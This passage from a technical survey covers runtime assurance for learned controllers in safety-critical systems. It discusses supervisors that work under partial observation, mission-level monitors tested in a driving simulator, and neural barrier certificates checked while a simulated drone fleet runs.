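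As with calibrated thresholds, the rates must be measured on failures similar to those that occur in operation. Al-Eryani adds that an attacker's false measurements have no fixed rate. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* reports that, in hardware tests of a related design, 92% of missions succeeded under combined attacks and environmental faults. That figure describes the whole system, so it doesn't show how often the monitor missed a failure.

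In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask what a supervisor can guarantee when it has only an uncertain estimate of the state. The September 2026 draft contains proofs but no experiments. They begin with an easy mistake, which is to ignore how the risk of a wrong acceptance grows when a controller can try again after a rejection. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands. If the controller proposes ten dangerous commands and the errors are independent, the chance that the test accepts at least one is about 40%. With fifty, it is about 92%. This can happen without a malicious controller, since many planners routinely generate several options and use the first one that passes.

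The remedy is to work out the permitted commands before considering any proposal. The supervisor first calculates a region that should contain the true state. It then permits only commands that are safe from every state in that region. If no command qualifies, it switches to the fallback. When fixed rules carry out this second step, without random sampling, the risk over the whole run is

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \eta$$

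Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is outside the calculated region at some point during the run, and $\eta$ is the remaining design risk, such as the fallback not working as proved. Simplex with a perfectly known state is the special case $\Gamma = 0$.

All the risk that depends on data is now in $\Gamma$, which has to cover every part of the state at every moment. If a supervisor estimates cross-track error, heading and speed with separate 95% ranges, and the errors are independent, all three ranges are right only 86% of the time. A ten-minute run also gives the estimates 15,000 chances to be wrong. Wan and colleagues note that a region calibrated on runs with one controller doesn't automatically keep its guarantee with another, which may take the system into different states. They also prove a limit, similar to the argument about the painted strip at night, for cases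 in which the measurements barely distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

As long as the supervisor and the fallback stay the same, a new controller can reduce performance but can't raise the bound on the risk, which helps engineers who often retrain their networks. For the taxiing aircraft, this holds only if the supervisor has its own source of position. If the supervisor uses the camera network's estimates, retraining that network changes $\Gamma$, and engineers have to measure it again.

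### Failures outside the written rule

A verified check can also miss a failure because nobody wrote a rule against it. The braking check prevents the aircraft from crossing the stop line, but it doesn't react if the aircraft turns onto the wrong taxiway and rolls along it safely.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested this kind of failure in a simple driving simulator. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. The researchers introduced faults into the high-level commands, so that a car might skip a checkpoint or take a route it couldn't finish, without necessarily driving dangerously. They ran each supervisor 108 times. Some supervisors checked only vehicle safety, such as the distance to other cars and the road's edge, and others also checked the mission.

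| Supervisor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Vehicle safety, looking ahead | 0% | 48% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 41% | 44% |
| Vehicle safety and mission, looking ahead | 59% | 73% |

The zeros follow from the experiment's design. A supervisor that has no information about checkpoints can't detect that the car has skipped one, and the researchers' own method had rules for exactly the kinds of fault they introduced. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults that nobody expected. The monitor in the fourth row detected 41% of the faults, but no more missions succeeded with it than without it, because it often reacted only when the mission could no longer be saved.

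When the full method checked commands only one step ahead, 52% of missions succeeded, compared with 72% at four steps. In runs without faults, the four-step version rejected 8% of the commands that would have been fine. The weakest part was the fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane. It had started in every failed run but couldn't rescue the mission, and most of these runs also ended in a vehicle safety violation. Engineers hadn't verified this fallback in the way Simplex requires.

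In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a learned controller completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a vehicle-safety supervisor and 75% with the full method. Adding rules works for goals that engineers can write down. But each rule needs its own measurements. A rule about restricted areas, for example, needs a reliable map and a reliable position estimate.

### Learned certificates, checked as the system runs

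Some researchers use learning to find the safety argument and ordinary calculation to check it. A certificate is a function of the system's state that proves a property if it meets certain conditions. For safety, the usual kind is a barrier function $B$. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, require that $B$ be at least zero in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and that wherever $B \ge 0$,

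$$\dot{B} + B \ge 0$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. $B$ may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

In the braking example, $B = d - v^2/2b$ is a natural choice because it is non-negative exactly in the recoverable set. At a constant 5 metres per second, $B$ falls by 5 every second, so the condition fails once $B$ drops below 5. This happens 17.5 metres before the line, one second before the aircraft leaves the recoverable set. A monitor that checks the condition would therefore warn while the brakes can still stop the aircraft. It would also warn about a controller that was going to brake hard at 16 metres and stop safely, since a broken condition means only that the proof has failed.

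For complicated systems, nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train one neural network to steer and another to serve as $B$. The second network may break the conditions in some states. Proving that it never does requires a model of the system and a search through all its states, and that search quickly becomes too large. Yu and colleagues instead check the conditions at the states the system visits and use the violations to retrain both networks.

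The researchers tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Before retraining, the drone was in a safe state 94.0% of the time. Retraining on collisions alone raised this to 96.6%, and retraining on broken certificate conditions raised it to 99.1%. The certificate thus helped them find dangerous behaviour that had not yet led to a collision.

The condition on $\dot{B}$ would be less useful as an alarm during operation. It held only 45% of the time before retraining and about 91% afterwards, so even after retraining, a monitor that raised an alarm at every violation would do so about 9% of the time, although the drone was unsafe less than 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues also do not guarantee that the repaired networks are correct.

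*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) verifies the certificate while the system runs. The monitor checks only a region around the current state that the system could reach soon. This proves that the system is safe for a limited time ahead, and the monitor needs no access to the controller. The guarantee is stronger than what a check of visited states provides, but it is useful only if the period is long enough for the fallback to act.

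When the system's motion is partly random, a certificate can only limit what happens on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) monitors certificates whose expected value must fall from one moment to the next. Its monitor guarantees a limit on the probability of any false alarm during a run, but how well it detects real violations has to be measured in experiments. Conformal thresholds calibrated on successful runs also limit false alarms without guaranteeing detection.

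All these monitors calculate the certificate from the system's state. In the drone test, the simulator supplied the positions of the eight nearest drones. A taxiing aircraft would again need to get its position from something other than its camera network.
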